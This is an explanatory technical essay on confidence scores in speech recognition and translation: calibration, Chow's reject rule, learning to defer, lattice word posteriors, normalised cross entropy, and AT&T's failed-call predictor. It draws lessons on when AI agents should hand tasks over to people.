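# What confidence estimation in speech recognition and machine translation teaches about when AI agents should hand over to people

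## Confidence scores and the decision to hand over

Confidence estimation assigns each output of a machine-learning system a number, called a confidence score, that indicates how likely the output is to be correct. Speech researchers took it up in the 1990s and translation researchers in the early 2000s, because their systems made too many errors to run unattended but too few to justify having a person check everything. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. At any step an agent may have to decide whether to continue, ask a question, stop or hand over to a person, and a confidence score is the obvious basis for that choice.

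A speech recogniser takes a recording and outputs the sequence of words it rates most probable. Developers measure its quality by the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, inserted and missing words divided by the number of words spoken. A machine translation system translates a sentence from one language into another. Wrong outputs from either system look much like right ones. A recogniser that turns "fifty" into "fifteen" still prints a correctly spelled word, and only someone who plays the recording will notice. A translation that has lost a "not" may read more smoothly than a faithful one, and to find the error, someone who knows both languages has to read the source too. Checking every output therefore takes most of the time the machine saves. A score that identified the likely errors would let people check only those.

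### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a recogniser transcribes 1,000 spoken order numbers and gets 900 right. If every transcript gets a confidence score of 0.9, the scores match the recogniser's overall accuracy but don't help anyone find the 100 errors. If every correct transcript instead gets 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5, the scores are poor estimates of the chance that a transcript is right, because that chance is actually 100% at 0.6 and zero at 0.5. But sorting by score puts all the errors at the bottom of the list.

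The flat score has good calibration and the squeezed score has good discrimination. A score is calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of the outputs scored p are correct. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* with a constant score set to the average success rate, which is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

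The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of wrong outputs accepted as the cut-off moves. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The flat score has an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the squeezed score has an AUC of 1.

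The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort the outputs into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. In each bin, they take the gap between the average score and the share of outputs that are correct. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. The flat score has an error of 0. For the squeezed score, 90% of the outputs have a gap of 0.4 and 10% have a gap of 0.5, so its error is 0.41.

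Of the two defects, bad calibration is much the easier to repair. Recalibration means learning, from labelled examples, a mapping that corrects the values of an existing score. Here the mapping would send 0.6 to 1 and 0.5 to 0, and the squeezed score would become perfect. No mapping can rescue the flat score, because it has only one value to map. (Speech researchers have often preferred a single measure that responds to both properties, normalised cross entropy.)

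Both summary figures can mislead someone who has to pick a cut-off. Expected calibration error depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and it averages over the whole range of scores. If a tenth of all outputs fall in one bin near the top, and their average confidence exceeds their accuracy by 0.07, the bin adds only 0.007 to the total, even though those may be the outputs that nobody will check. AUC averages over all pairs of one right and one wrong output, so it can be respectable even when a few errors are at the very top of the ranking.

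A more accurate system does not necessarily have better confidence scores. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer image classifier from 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2015–16 on the same 100-category test. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new one was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. During one stretch of the large network's training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence in them, and a larger network has more capacity to do so.

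### What the remaining outputs look like

A system that uses a score this way needs a threshold below which it does not send outputs automatically. Raising the threshold leaves fewer outputs for the machine and, if the score is any good at separating right outputs from wrong ones, a lower error rate among them. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave this trade-off its standard form, as one between coverage, the share of cases the system handles by itself, and risk, the average loss on those cases. If all errors count the same, risk is the error rate. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

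For the squeezed score, the curve stays at zero up to 90% coverage and then climbs to 10%. The flat score gives no basis for sorting, so an operator who wants to automate half the order numbers must pick them at random, and the curve stays at 10% throughout. Real scores fall in between. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used an image classifier's highest output probability as the score. The classifier's error rate was about 6.5% on all images, 4.9% at 96% coverage, and 1.5% at 85%. At 79% coverage it was 0.9%, so dropping about a fifth of the images removed most of the errors.

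They chose these thresholds to meet a target error rate because costs, such as the cost of disengaging an autopilot, are often hard to state. Their procedure sorts a labelled sample by score and searches for the threshold that keeps the most cases while a statistical upper bound on the error rate stays below the target. The curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so the scores need not be calibrated. The guarantee on the error rate holds only for new cases from the same source as the labelled sample.

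Tightening the threshold also has limits. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for some data distributions, a linear classifier guaranteed to make no errors must reject every case, even when the data is noise-free.

### Chow's rule

Where the costs are known, they settle the threshold. Let p be the probability that an output is correct, C the cost of an error that goes through, and h the cost of a human check. Using the output unchecked costs (1 − p) × C on average. Having a person check it costs h, provided the person always catches the error. Automating is cheaper when

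(1 − p) × C < h, that is, when p > 1 − h/C.

This is Chow's rule, which *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described for rejecting uncertain cases in pattern recognition. No other rule achieves a lower error rate while rejecting the same share of cases. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the quality of the machine affects how many outputs meet the threshold but not where it is set.

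If an error costs C = 50 and a human check costs h = 2, the threshold is 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. An output with a 0.99 chance of being right costs 0.50 on average unchecked, so checking it wastes 1.50. An output with a 0.90 chance costs 5 on average unchecked, so checking it saves 3. With the flat score of 0.9, all 1,000 order numbers go to a person, at a cost of 2,000. Checking none of them would let through 100 errors, at a cost of 5,000. With the squeezed score, everything also goes to a person, since 0.6 is below 0.96. After that score is recalibrated, only the 100 wrong transcripts go to a person, and the cost falls to 200.

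Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without checking which outputs were wrong. When the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.96, the newly rejected outputs each have a 4% to 5% chance of being wrong, so counting the new rejections at each step gives the number of errors removed. This is useful for anyone who lacks labelled data, but it works only if the probabilities are right.

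The rule assumes that the person makes no mistakes and is always available at the price h, that each case ends after one decision, and that the score is calibrated, at least around the threshold. The first assumption is false in most workplaces, where reviewers miss errors and callers lose time waiting for an operator. The second fits a single transcript or sentence far better than it fits an agent, which may send an email at step three that nobody can retract at step nine.

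The calibration assumption is a long-standing problem. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. On remote-sensing images from several sensors, they got better results with a separate threshold for each class. The assumption matters most when an error costs far more than a check, but that is also when it is hardest to verify. If an error costs 1,000 and a check still costs 2, the threshold rises to 0.998. To be 95% sure that outputs scored at that level are wrong no more than twice in a thousand, one would need to test about 1,500 of them against known answers and find no errors.

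### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it processes in use. For example, a speech recogniser built on dictated news copy may be used for callers in moving cars, or a translation system built on parliamentary debates may be given package leaflets. Guo and colleagues state that the recalibration methods they compare assume training, validation and test data from the same distribution. Under shift that assumption fails, and the mapping these methods learn may no longer fit.

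A shift to noisier recordings does little harm if the scores fall in step with the accuracy, because 0.97 still means 97%. Coverage falls and people get more work, but the rule still leads to the right decisions. The harm comes when the relation between score and correctness changes. Suppose that on the new data, outputs scored 0.97 are right only 90% of the time. They still clear the threshold of 0.96, so they go through unchecked. The expected cost of errors is then 0.10 × 50 = 5 per output, rather than the 0.03 × 50 = 1.50 implied by the score, while a check costs 2. Over a thousand such outputs, the operator pays 5,000 for errors when checking them all would have cost 2,000.

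A confidence score that is too high can do far more harm than one that is too low. A score that is too low leads to a needless check, which wastes at most h, here 2 per item, while a score that is too high can cost up to C − h, here 48. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) presents a formal model of handing over that bounds the excess cost of a decision rule by the miscalibration of its estimate of success. The paper concludes that improving this estimate does more good than refining the rule, and that such a system fails when its predictions are confidently wrong.

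Overconfidence is also harder to notice than underconfidence, because an operator who automates the high-scoring outputs stops learning whether they are correct. The operator can detect it by checking a random sample of those outputs. Among 100 outputs scored 0.97, there should be about three errors. In the shifted case there would be about ten, which would happen by chance in only about one in a thousand samples if the scores were accurate. Checking the sample costs 200. If the score still ranks outputs well on the new data, the operator can recalibrate it with fresh labels. If the ranking has collapsed as well, the score is now something like the flat score.

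### Comparing the machine with the person

Dropping the flawless human changes the arithmetic. Let q be the probability that the person gets the case right. Handing over now costs h + (1 − q) × C, and automating is cheaper when p > q − h/C. Shaikh derives this same threshold for the last step of a task, with a stronger model in the role of the person; setting q = 1 gives Chow's rule back. A reviewer who is right 98% of the time on every case merely lowers the bar, from 0.96 to 0.94. More interesting is a reviewer whose accuracy varies from case to case. With C = 50 and h = 2 as before:

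| Machine right | Person right | Cost of automating | Cost of handing over | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 10 | 2 | hand over |
| 80% | 75% | 10 | 14.50 | automate |
| 95% | 98% | 2.50 | 3 | automate |

The machine's confidence score is the same in the first two rows, but the right decision differs, so no threshold on that score alone can give the right decision in both.

Learning to defer is an attempt to train a system to make this comparison. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the idea in *Predict Responsibly*. Their model either predicts or outputs PASS, which hands the decision to a person. Training minimises the combined loss, counting the model's loss when it predicts and the person's when it passes. They proved that if the person's loss is the same on every case, as it is for an oracle who never errs, the method reduces to ordinary rejection with a fixed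 penalty. In their example, a model that detects melanoma is weak on the non-pigmented form, so ordinary rejection would send those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even weaker on that form, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the optimal rule for cases where a person's check carries no extra penalty: the machine should hand over when the person is at least as likely to be right as its best answer. They show that the natural way to apply this rule, training the machine first and then comparing separate confidence estimates for machine and person, can go wrong when the machine has limited capacity. In their example, the data contain a majority group, which the person classifies perfectly, and a minority group. A simple classifier trained on all the data fits neither group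 well. If it is trained jointly with the rule for handing over, it can leave the majority to the person and use its capacity on the minority. Their method trains the two jointly by treating "defer" as one more class the classifier can output.

For this, the developer needs a record of what people decided on cases whose true answer is known, and such records are often missing outside research projects. Madras and colleagues themselves used partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some biased and some inconsistent. Deferring made the combined system more accurate and less biased in those simulations, which is good evidence for the method but rather weak evidence about real judges or doctors. Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, model the person as a fixed predictor, so their theory doesn't cover a reviewer who tires, or who grows careless because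 the machine is usually right.

They do, however, account for reviewers' limited time by capping the share of cases the system may defer. If reviewers are flawless but can take only one case in ten, and more than one in ten falls below Chow's threshold, the best policy is to send them the tenth with the lowest scores, so the score only has to rank cases correctly. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) surveys later work that extends the approach to several experts with different strengths.

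### Abstaining, deferring, escalating, asking

"Handing over" covers several acts that have different drawbacks. Abstention is declining to answer or act, whatever happens next, as when a voice system says "I didn't understand" and hangs up. Deferral is passing the case to another decision-maker, human or machine, as when a small language model forwards a hard question to a larger one. Escalation is deferral to a person. Clarification is asking the user for missing information while keeping control of the task.

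The right response depends on why the system is uncertain. Lin and colleagues distinguish ambiguity in the request, which calls for a question to the user, from missing knowledge, which calls for looking something up or deferring. If an agent is told to move "the meeting with Anna" and the calendar lists two Annas, it should ask the user, because support desk staff can't know which Anna the user meant. If the same agent can't tell whether company policy allows a refund, it should ask a supervisor rather than the customer. A confidence score of 0.7 could occur in either case. Timing also matters. Lin and colleagues point out that two half-finished tasks can have the same risk of failure even though asking a question would save one and it is too late to save the other.

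## Word probabilities from a speech recogniser's alternatives

Before neural networks were used for the whole task, speech recognisers combined two models. The acoustic model estimated P(A | W), the probability of the audio A if the speaker had said the word sequence W. The language model estimated P(W), the probability of that word sequence in English, without using the recording. The recogniser multiplied the two and output the sequence with the highest product.

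It is tempting to use this product as a confidence score, since it comes free with every transcript. But an operator needs the probability of the words given the audio, which by Bayes' rule is

P(W | A) = P(W) × P(A | W) / P(A),

and the recogniser leaves out P(A), the probability of the audio whatever the words. The omission does no harm when the recogniser chooses a transcript. All the candidates have to account for the same recording, so dividing each product by the same P(A) would not change their order. Across recordings, though, the product is useless. Recognisers typically cut the audio into about a hundred frames a second and multiply in a factor for each frame, so a four-second sentence gets a vastly smaller product than a two-second one, and a slammed door lowers the product for right and wrong transcripts alike.

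Developers can estimate P(A) with a general model of speech sounds that ignores words, or by adding up the products for all the transcripts the recogniser considered. With the second method, each transcript's probability is its share of the total. In *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues (1997) used both methods to tag recognised words as correct or incorrect in Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. Tagging every word as correct would have been wrong for 48.9% of the words. Tags based on their best general-model score were wrong for 34.7%, and tags based on shares of the total were wrong for 31.4%.

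### Adding up the alternatives

A whole transcript can be improbable even if most of its words are probably right, so the useful number is the probability of each word, which speech researchers call the word posterior probability. It is the sum of the probabilities of all transcripts that have that word in that place. *Finding consensus in speech recognition* (Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, 2000) lists ten candidate transcripts for one short utterance. The most probable, "I do inside", has a probability of 0.16. The word "I" begins four of the ten, and its total is 0.34. The word "by" begins the other six, and its total is 0.45, although none of those six has a probability above 0.11. Taking the word with the highest total in each place gives "by doing fine". The speaker had said "I'm doing fine", so this method got one word wrong, while the most probable transcript got all three wrong.

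A list of ten or even 300 candidate transcripts covers little of what the speaker might have said. If each word of a 17-word sentence has two plausible readings, there are 131,072 possible transcripts. Recognisers therefore store their candidates as a lattice, which is a network of words linked in sequence. Each link is a word with a start and end time, and each path from beginning to end is a possible transcript. The lattices that Mangu and colleagues used for 2,427 utterances held about 10^81 paths.

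Suppose a caller orders "fifty boxes", and the recogniser keeps these six links:

| Word | From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| fifty | start | 0.42 s | 4 |
| fifty | start | 0.45 s | 2 |
| fifteen | start | 0.45 s | 4 |
| boxes | 0.42 s | end | 3 |
| foxes | 0.42 s | end | 1 |
| boxes | 0.45 s | end | 4 |

Each link's weight combines its word's acoustic and language-model probabilities. Real weights are minute, but only their ratios matter, so this example uses small whole numbers. A path's weight is the product of its links' weights. There are four paths: "fifty boxes" by way of 0.42 s (4 × 3 = 12), "fifty foxes" (4 × 1 = 4), "fifty boxes" by way of 0.45 s (2 × 4 = 8) and "fifteen boxes" (4 × 4 = 16). Their weights total 40. The recogniser outputs the heaviest path, "fifteen boxes", which has a probability of 16/40 = 0.40.

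The forward–backward algorithm gets the same sums without listing all 10^81 paths, which would be impossible. Its computation grows with the number of links rather than the number of paths. It first works from left to right, storing at each junction the total weight of all routes from the start. This is 1 at the start, 4 at 0.42 s, and 2 + 4 = 6 at 0.45 s. It then works from right to left, storing the total weight of all routes from each junction to the end. This is 1 at the end, 3 + 1 = 4 at 0.42 s, and 4 at 0.45 s. The weight of all paths through a link is the forward total where the link begins, times the link's own weight, times the backward total where it ends. For "fifteen" this is 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, or 0.40 of the total. For the "boxes" that starts at 0.45 s, it is 6 × 4 × 1 = 24, or 0.60.

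### Scaling down the acoustic scores

The weights in this example are less extreme than a recogniser's own. An acoustic model treats every frame as independent evidence, although neighbouring frames, a hundredth of a second apart, are nearly identical. It therefore counts much the same evidence many times, which turns small differences between candidates into huge ones. Developers had long compensated by multiplying the logarithm of the language-model probability by a constant, which was 12 in the Switchboard recogniser that Mangu and colleagues used. To calculate word probabilities, Mangu and colleagues instead divided the logarithm of the acoustic probability by 12 and left the language-model probability unchanged.

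Both formulas rank the candidates the same way, because they differ only by a common factor, but they give quite different probabilities. If the paths in the example differ only in their acoustic part, undoing the division raises every ratio between them to the twelfth power. The ratio of 16 to 12 between the two heaviest paths becomes about 32 to 1, and the probability of "fifteen" rises from 0.40 to 0.97. The transcripts don't show this difference, but with the higher probability, an operator using a threshold of 0.96 would send out the wrong order unchecked.

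### Merging duplicates

"Fifty" occurs twice in the lattice, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20, because the recogniser found two possible end times for the word, 0.42 and 0.45 seconds. The difference doesn't matter to the operator, so the two probabilities are added, giving "fifty" 0.60 against 0.40 for "fifteen". Without this step, the correct word, "fifty", would have looked no more likely than "fifteen". The same method gives "boxes" 0.90 and "foxes" 0.10.

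Mangu and colleagues automated this step. Their algorithm joins links that carry the same word and overlap in time. It then groups different words that compete for the same stretch of audio, preferring those that sound alike, until all the groups form a single sequence. The result, which they called a confusion network, is a series of slots, each holding a few rival words with their probabilities. If some paths have no word in a slot, their combined probability goes to an empty word, which covers the possibility that the speaker said nothing there. If even one improbable path runs through "be" and then "me", the algorithm cannot treat the two words as rivals, however similar they sound, so it deletes all links with a probability below 0.001 before grouping.

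Choosing the top word in every slot lowered the word error rate from 38.5% to 37.3% on Switchboard and from 33.1% to 32.5% on recordings of radio and television news. The share of Switchboard sentences with at least one error rose slightly, from 65.3% to 65.8%. This is as expected, because the heaviest path is more likely to get the whole sentence right.

The variation in accuracy between slots is more interesting for error detection. A quarter of the slots had only one candidate, which was correct 97% of the time. Another quarter had two, and the more probable one was correct 90% of the time. Where the two best candidates had similar scores, taking the higher one was hardly better than choosing between them at random. The slots with one or two candidates were thus fairly safe, and most of the errors were in the other half of the text.

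Wessel, Schlüter and colleagues (2001), in *Confidence Measures for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, tested word probabilities from lattices on five corpora. They used a threshold to tag each recognised word as correct or false, and compared the result with a baseline that tags every word as correct. The word probabilities cut the share of wrong tags by 19% to 35%. For a recogniser that gets 200 words in 1,000 wrong, a cut of that size would leave 130 to 162 wrong tags. Some would be errors tagged as correct, and others would be correct words that a person would check unnecessarily.

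### Normalised cross entropy

Counting wrong tags shows how a score performs at one threshold. It takes no account of how confident the score was in each wrong word. Speech researchers therefore came to prefer normalised cross entropy, or NCE, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced. NIST's *A Tutorial introduction to the ideas behind Normalized cross-entropy* defines it as follows. Let M be the number of words in the recogniser's output, m the number of correct ones, p = m/M the share correct, and c(w) the confidence score of word w. Then

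Hmax = −m × log₂ p − (M − m) × log₂(1 − p)

NCE = [Hmax + Σ log₂ c(w) over the correct words + Σ log₂(1 − c(w)) over the wrong words] / Hmax.

Hmax is the uncertainty, in bits, about which words are right for someone who knows only the overall share of correct words, p. The two sums are negative and penalise low scores on correct words and high scores on wrong ones. NCE is the fraction of the uncertainty that the scores remove. It is 1 if the scores are perfect and 0 if every word has the score p. If it is negative, the operator would do better to ignore the scores and use the recogniser's average accuracy for every word.

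For ten words, eight of them correct, Hmax is 7.22 bits. Three ways of scoring them give these results:

| Scores | Penalty on the 8 correct words | Penalty on the 2 wrong words | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every word | 2.58 | 4.64 | 0 |
| 0.9 on correct words, 0.5 on wrong words | 1.22 | 2.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 on every word | 0.12 | 13.29 | −0.86 |

Neither the scores in the top row nor those in the bottom row separate right from wrong at all. The whole difference in NCE, between 0 and −0.86, comes from overconfidence on two words. Poor calibration can also hide perfect discrimination. The 1,000 order numbers that got 0.6 when correct and 0.5 when wrong have an NCE of −0.63, which recalibration would raise to 1.

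NCE's penalty for a wrong word grows without limit as the word's score approaches 1. At exactly 1 the penalty would be infinite, because it depends on log₂ 0, so NIST's scoring program replaces 1 with 0.9999999. Even then the penalty is about 23 bits, over three times the entire uncertainty in the ten-word example. If the scores on the other nine words were perfect, the NCE would still be −2.2. This severity suits an operator for whom an unchecked error is far worse than a check. But it makes the measure sensitive to a handful of words, and a low NCE alone doesn't show whether the scores rank the words poorly or are only too high or too low.

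Stemmer, Steidl and colleagues (2002) point out in *Comparison and combination of confidence measures* that NCE does not allow a fair comparison between recognisers, because it depends on the recogniser's error rate despite the normalisation. It is safer to use NCE to compare two ways of scoring the same output.

They did that with more than twenty measures on spontaneous German dialogues, where their recogniser got 64.6% of the words right. For each measure, they trained a small classifier to turn its values into a confidence score. The raw acoustic score reached an NCE of only 0.022, which supports the argument about the missing P(A). The language-model score reached 0.042. The word posterior probability was the best single measure, at 0.126, and a neural network that combined all the measures reached 0.241.

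The posterior probability comes from the recogniser's own two models, so where a model is wrong, the probability is likely to be wrong too. Other measures can indicate where the models are weak. For example, a word that was rare in the training recordings has a poorly trained acoustic model, and recognisers get short words wrong more often than long ones. Weintraub and colleagues combined 13 measures, including the posterior probability, in a neural network that tagged 27.7% of words wrongly, against 31.4% for the posterior probability alone. Leaving out the posterior probability raised the figure to 29.6%, a larger increase than leaving out any other measure caused. The language-model score was nearly useless alone, with 46.2% of tags wrong. Yet leaving it out increased the errors more than leaving out any of the acoustic scores, which were much stronger alone but largely duplicated one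 another.

### Missing alternatives

Word probabilities from lattices tend to be too high. The true P(A) includes every sequence of words the speaker could have said, but the lattice holds only some of them. A recogniser has to discard most partial transcripts to finish its search, and deleting improbable links removes more. The total is therefore too small, and each remaining word gets too large a share. In the list of ten candidates from Mangu and colleagues, the probabilities add up to 0.79. If those ten were the only candidates left, the share of "by" would rise from 0.45 to 0.57, even though the correct word is "I'm", which appears in none of the ten.

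When a slot has only one candidate left, that candidate's probability is 1 or very close to it, yet 3% of these words were wrong. Chow's rule sets the threshold at 1 − h/C, which is below 1 whenever the cost of checking, h, is above zero, so the rule always accepts a wrong word with a probability of 1.

The common remedy is to recalibrate the probabilities with a second model. Mangu and colleagues cite earlier work that used logistic regression, neural networks or decision trees for this. A decision tree sorts words into groups, called leaves, using a series of yes/no tests, such as whether a word's probability is above 0.8. In the simplest version, every word in a leaf gets the same score, which is the share of that leaf's words that were correct in labelled data. If the single-candidate words formed their own leaf, each would get 0.97 instead of 1. NIST recommends the same kind of binning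 to anyone whose scores are informative but imprecise.

The neural network that Weintraub and colleagues trained on 13 measures was also well calibrated. Its scores stayed close to the share of words that were correct, and its NCE on the test words works out at 0.20. Confidence scores can also help improve the transcripts themselves, which recalibration leaves unchanged. Evermann and Woodland (2000) derived such scores from the confusion networks of Cambridge University's recogniser for telephone conversations, and used them to combine the outputs of different systems. According to Mangu and colleagues, this gave a word error rate 0.3 percentage points lower than ROVER, a popular method that chooses each word by voting among the recognisers' outputs.

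A decision tree corrects the average effect of missing alternatives. In *Compensating for Word Posterior Estimation Bias in Confusion Networks*, Hillard and Ostendorf (2006) addressed the missing alternatives themselves, slot by slot. They trained a classifier to estimate, from features of the network, the probability that the correct word is missing from a slot, and then adjusted the probabilities of the words that are there. If the classifier put that probability at 20% in the example, "fifty" would fall from 0.60 to 0.48 and "fifteen" from 0.40 to 0.32. The method reduced the overall bias of the word probabilities and improved the confidence estimates. It also gives an operator an estimate of the chance that none of the candidates is right, which a single corrected score does not. A caller can choose between "fifty" and "fifteen" by answering one question, but if the right word is probably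 missing, it makes more sense to ask the caller to repeat the order.

A recogniser cannot find a word that is not in its vocabulary, however thoroughly it searches, so it outputs something else, often a word that differs by a single speech sound. Williams and Renals (1998), in *Confidence Measures Derived from an Acceptor HMM*, explain why such errors are hard to catch. The substituted word matches the sound closely, and the crude pronunciations in the recogniser's dictionary produce mismatches of similar size for words it gets right. Non-speech noises are easy to reject because they fit every word badly. When Williams and Renals cut the vocabulary from 60,000 words to 5,000, the share of spoken words outside it rose from 0.58% to 8.56%, and rejecting doubtful words helped much more. With fewer words to choose from, the nearest substitute sounded less like what the speaker had said. Presumably,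 enlarging a vocabulary makes these errors rarer but the remaining ones harder to detect.

### New recordings and other people's recognisers

A correction fitted on one set of recordings may not suit new ones. For example, a decision tree fitted on easy recordings will tend to be overconfident on hard ones. A bigger change in the recordings can make the confidence ranking itself less reliable. Williams and Renals compared confidence measures on read business news and on broadcast news, which mixes studio speech with interviews, music and noise. On the read speech, two measures that depend on the language model, the word's language-model probability and the number of rival candidates in the lattice, did at least as well as the acoustic measures. Both did badly on broadcast news because the looser speech fitted the language model less well. In the noisiest recordings, the language model did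 not help to find errors.

One acoustic measure showed the opposite pattern: it was poor at finding errors in clean read speech but worked well in the noisiest broadcasts. It measures how widely the acoustic model spreads its probability over the possible speech sounds in each frame, whatever words the recogniser chose. Williams and Renals used it to remove unrecognisable audio before recognition. The measure that worked best on read speech would have been a poor choice for the broadcasts.

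They also looked for the best single threshold across all seven acoustic conditions in the broadcast data, from clean planned speech to heavy noise. That threshold rejected too much of the clean speech and too little of the noisy speech. One threshold would have been enough if the scores had been calibrated, but they were averages over frames rather than probabilities of being correct. The same score therefore corresponded to different chances of being correct in different conditions. An operator with such scores needs either a separate threshold for each condition or a mapping that takes the condition into account.

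Many operators can't alter the recogniser. They buy it, or send it audio over a network, and get back words with a confidence score that the vendor designed for customers in general. Yu, Li and Deng (2011), in *Calibration of Confidence Measures In Speech Recognition*, addressed this case by training a separate model for each application. The model runs after the recogniser and combines its generic score with information such as how words are distributed in that application. In a pizza-ordering service, say, "large" may be right nearly every time at a score of 0.6, while a street name with the same score may be wrong half the time. They tried three kinds of model: a maximum entropy model, a conventional neural network and a deep belief network, which is a neural network with several layers trained one after another.

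On a variety of tasks, this step raised the NCE significantly and lowered the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong words accepted equals the share of correct words rejected. The lower equal error rate shows that the ranking improved as well as the values. A mapping that uses only the score and keeps the scores in order cannot improve the ranking, but one that also uses the word can, because it puts "large" at 0.6 above the street name at 0.6. This mapping needs labelled examples from the application itself, so someone has to transcribe a sample of its calls before the scores can be trusted there.

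## Two telephone systems that decided when to fetch a person

In one call to AT&T's automated customer service, the system misheard a ten-digit phone number, asked the caller to repeat it, and then placed the call. Transferring the caller to an operator at the first error would have wasted the operator's time. A confidence score can show that the system has probably misheard a number, but not whether the call will end badly, because the system can ask again. The decision to transfer a caller therefore depends on the probability that the whole conversation will fail, and the system has to estimate this while an operator can still step in.

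AT&T's system, called How May I Help You, greeted callers with that question and let them answer in their own words. It chose among 14 tasks, such as making a collect call or giving credit for a wrong number, and sent all other requests to an operator. In *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System*, Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues (2002) used the logs of 4,692 calls from real customers to learn which calls would go wrong. They knew of no earlier attempt to learn this from a dialogue system's logs.

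### What counted as a failed call

The system completed the right task in about 67% of calls. In the others, the caller hung up, a human agent took over, or the system completed the wrong task. Walker and colleagues labeled all these other calls as failures. Agents could take over because the system was experimental and an agent listened to every call. Their only instruction was to step in when they perceived a problem. The labels are noisy because a cautious agent may have taken over calls that the system would have gone on to complete correctly, and a caller may have hung up because a child started crying. The program trained on these labels therefore learned to predict what callers and agents did, which is not quite the same as whether the system would have failed.

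For each exchange (one turn by the system and one by the caller), the program had the recogniser's transcript, the length of the caller's speech in seconds and a confidence score for each possible task. It also had running counts of how often the system had repeated a question or asked for confirmation. A learning program called RIPPER turned these records into if–then rules. One rule predicted failure if the caller's second turn lasted at least 3.12 seconds, the system classified it as a request to dial a number, and a separate predictor marked it as misunderstood. The system often mistook long utterances for dialling requests, and those calls tended to fail.

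### Early warnings and accurate ones

Walker and colleagues trained the rules on 3,825 calls and tested them on the other 867. Predicting success for every call would have been right 67.1% of the time. After one exchange, the rules were only slightly better, at 69.6%. After two exchanges, they were right 78.1% to 80.3% of the time, depending on which inputs they used. Using the whole call raised accuracy to 87.0%, but by then it was too late to transfer the caller.

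The overall accuracy combines two kinds of error, false alarms and missed failures. After one exchange, the rules flagged about 159 of the 867 test calls as likely failures. About 90 of these failed and the other 69 were false alarms, while the rules missed about 195 other failures. After two exchanges, the rules flagged 176 calls, of which 142 failed and 34 succeeded. The second exchange halved the false alarms and raised the share of failures caught from just under a third to half.

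Waiting for that second exchange keeps the caller longer with a system that may be failing. In 23% of calls there were only two exchanges, so the better warning came when the call was nearly over. An AI agent has the same problem if it recognises its mistake only after sending a payment.

Whether either warning is good enough depends on what the errors cost. A needless transfer wastes an operator's time, and a failed call may lose the company a customer. Walker and colleagues treated the two errors as equally costly, but noted that the costs would differ between installations and that RIPPER could take the difference into account. Suppose an operator can resolve any call at a cost of 1, and a failed call costs C. After two exchanges, 81% of the flagged calls failed, so by Chow's rule the company should transfer them if C is above 1.24. But 21% of the unflagged calls failed as well. If C is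 above 4.8, the company should transfer those too, and the prediction no longer affects any decision. After one exchange, the prediction is useful over a narrower range, with C between about 1.8 and 3.6. Outside these ranges, a company would need rules trained for its own costs, or a probability for each call instead of a yes or no.

### Calls that seemed to go well

The rules were much better at catching some failures than others. After two exchanges, they flagged these shares of the test calls:

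| How the call ended | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Right task completed | 582 | 34 (6%) |
| Wrong task completed | 108 | 34 (31%) |
| Agent took over | 104 | 61 (59%) |
| Caller hung up | 73 | 47 (64%) |

In one of the wrong-task calls, the caller wanted to know the amount of a bill. The system took this as a request to charge a phone call to another number, asked for the numbers it needed, and thanked the caller. In the system's logs, the call looked much like a success. The agent listening in did not take over in this or any of the other 107 wrong-task calls, so both the rules and a person missed these failures.

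Walker and colleagues suspected that the rules missed these calls mainly because the training data had few of them. To check, they trained and tested new rules on equal numbers of successful and wrong-task calls. The new rules caught 79% of the wrong-task calls, and Walker and colleagues concluded that such calls are not inherently harder to predict than other failures. That seems too optimistic, because the share of successful calls flagged by mistake also rose, from 6% to 39%. At those rates, the rules would catch 85 wrong-task calls in the original test set but also flag about 226 of its 582 successful calls. Balancing the data seems mostly to have made the rules more likely to predict failure. There was also no similar test on hang-ups or takeovers to compare with.

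### Predicting whether the system had understood

The separate predictor in the rule about long utterances classified each exchange on its own into one of four categories: the system understood the caller; it got the task right but a phone or card number wrong; it got the task wrong; or it received no speech to process. The predictor was right 90.1% of the time, compared with 43.1% for always choosing the most common category, no speech. When it only had to separate understood exchanges from all others, it was right 92.4% of the time.

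Walker and colleagues also gave the call-level rules human labels showing whether the system had understood each exchange, which is the information a perfect predictor would provide. The labels raised the rules' accuracy after two exchanges from 78.1% to 85.7%, almost as high as when the rules had the whole call but no labels. The automatic predictor was over 90% accurate, but it raised the rules' accuracy only to 79.2%, about a seventh of the gain from the human labels and small enough to be chance.

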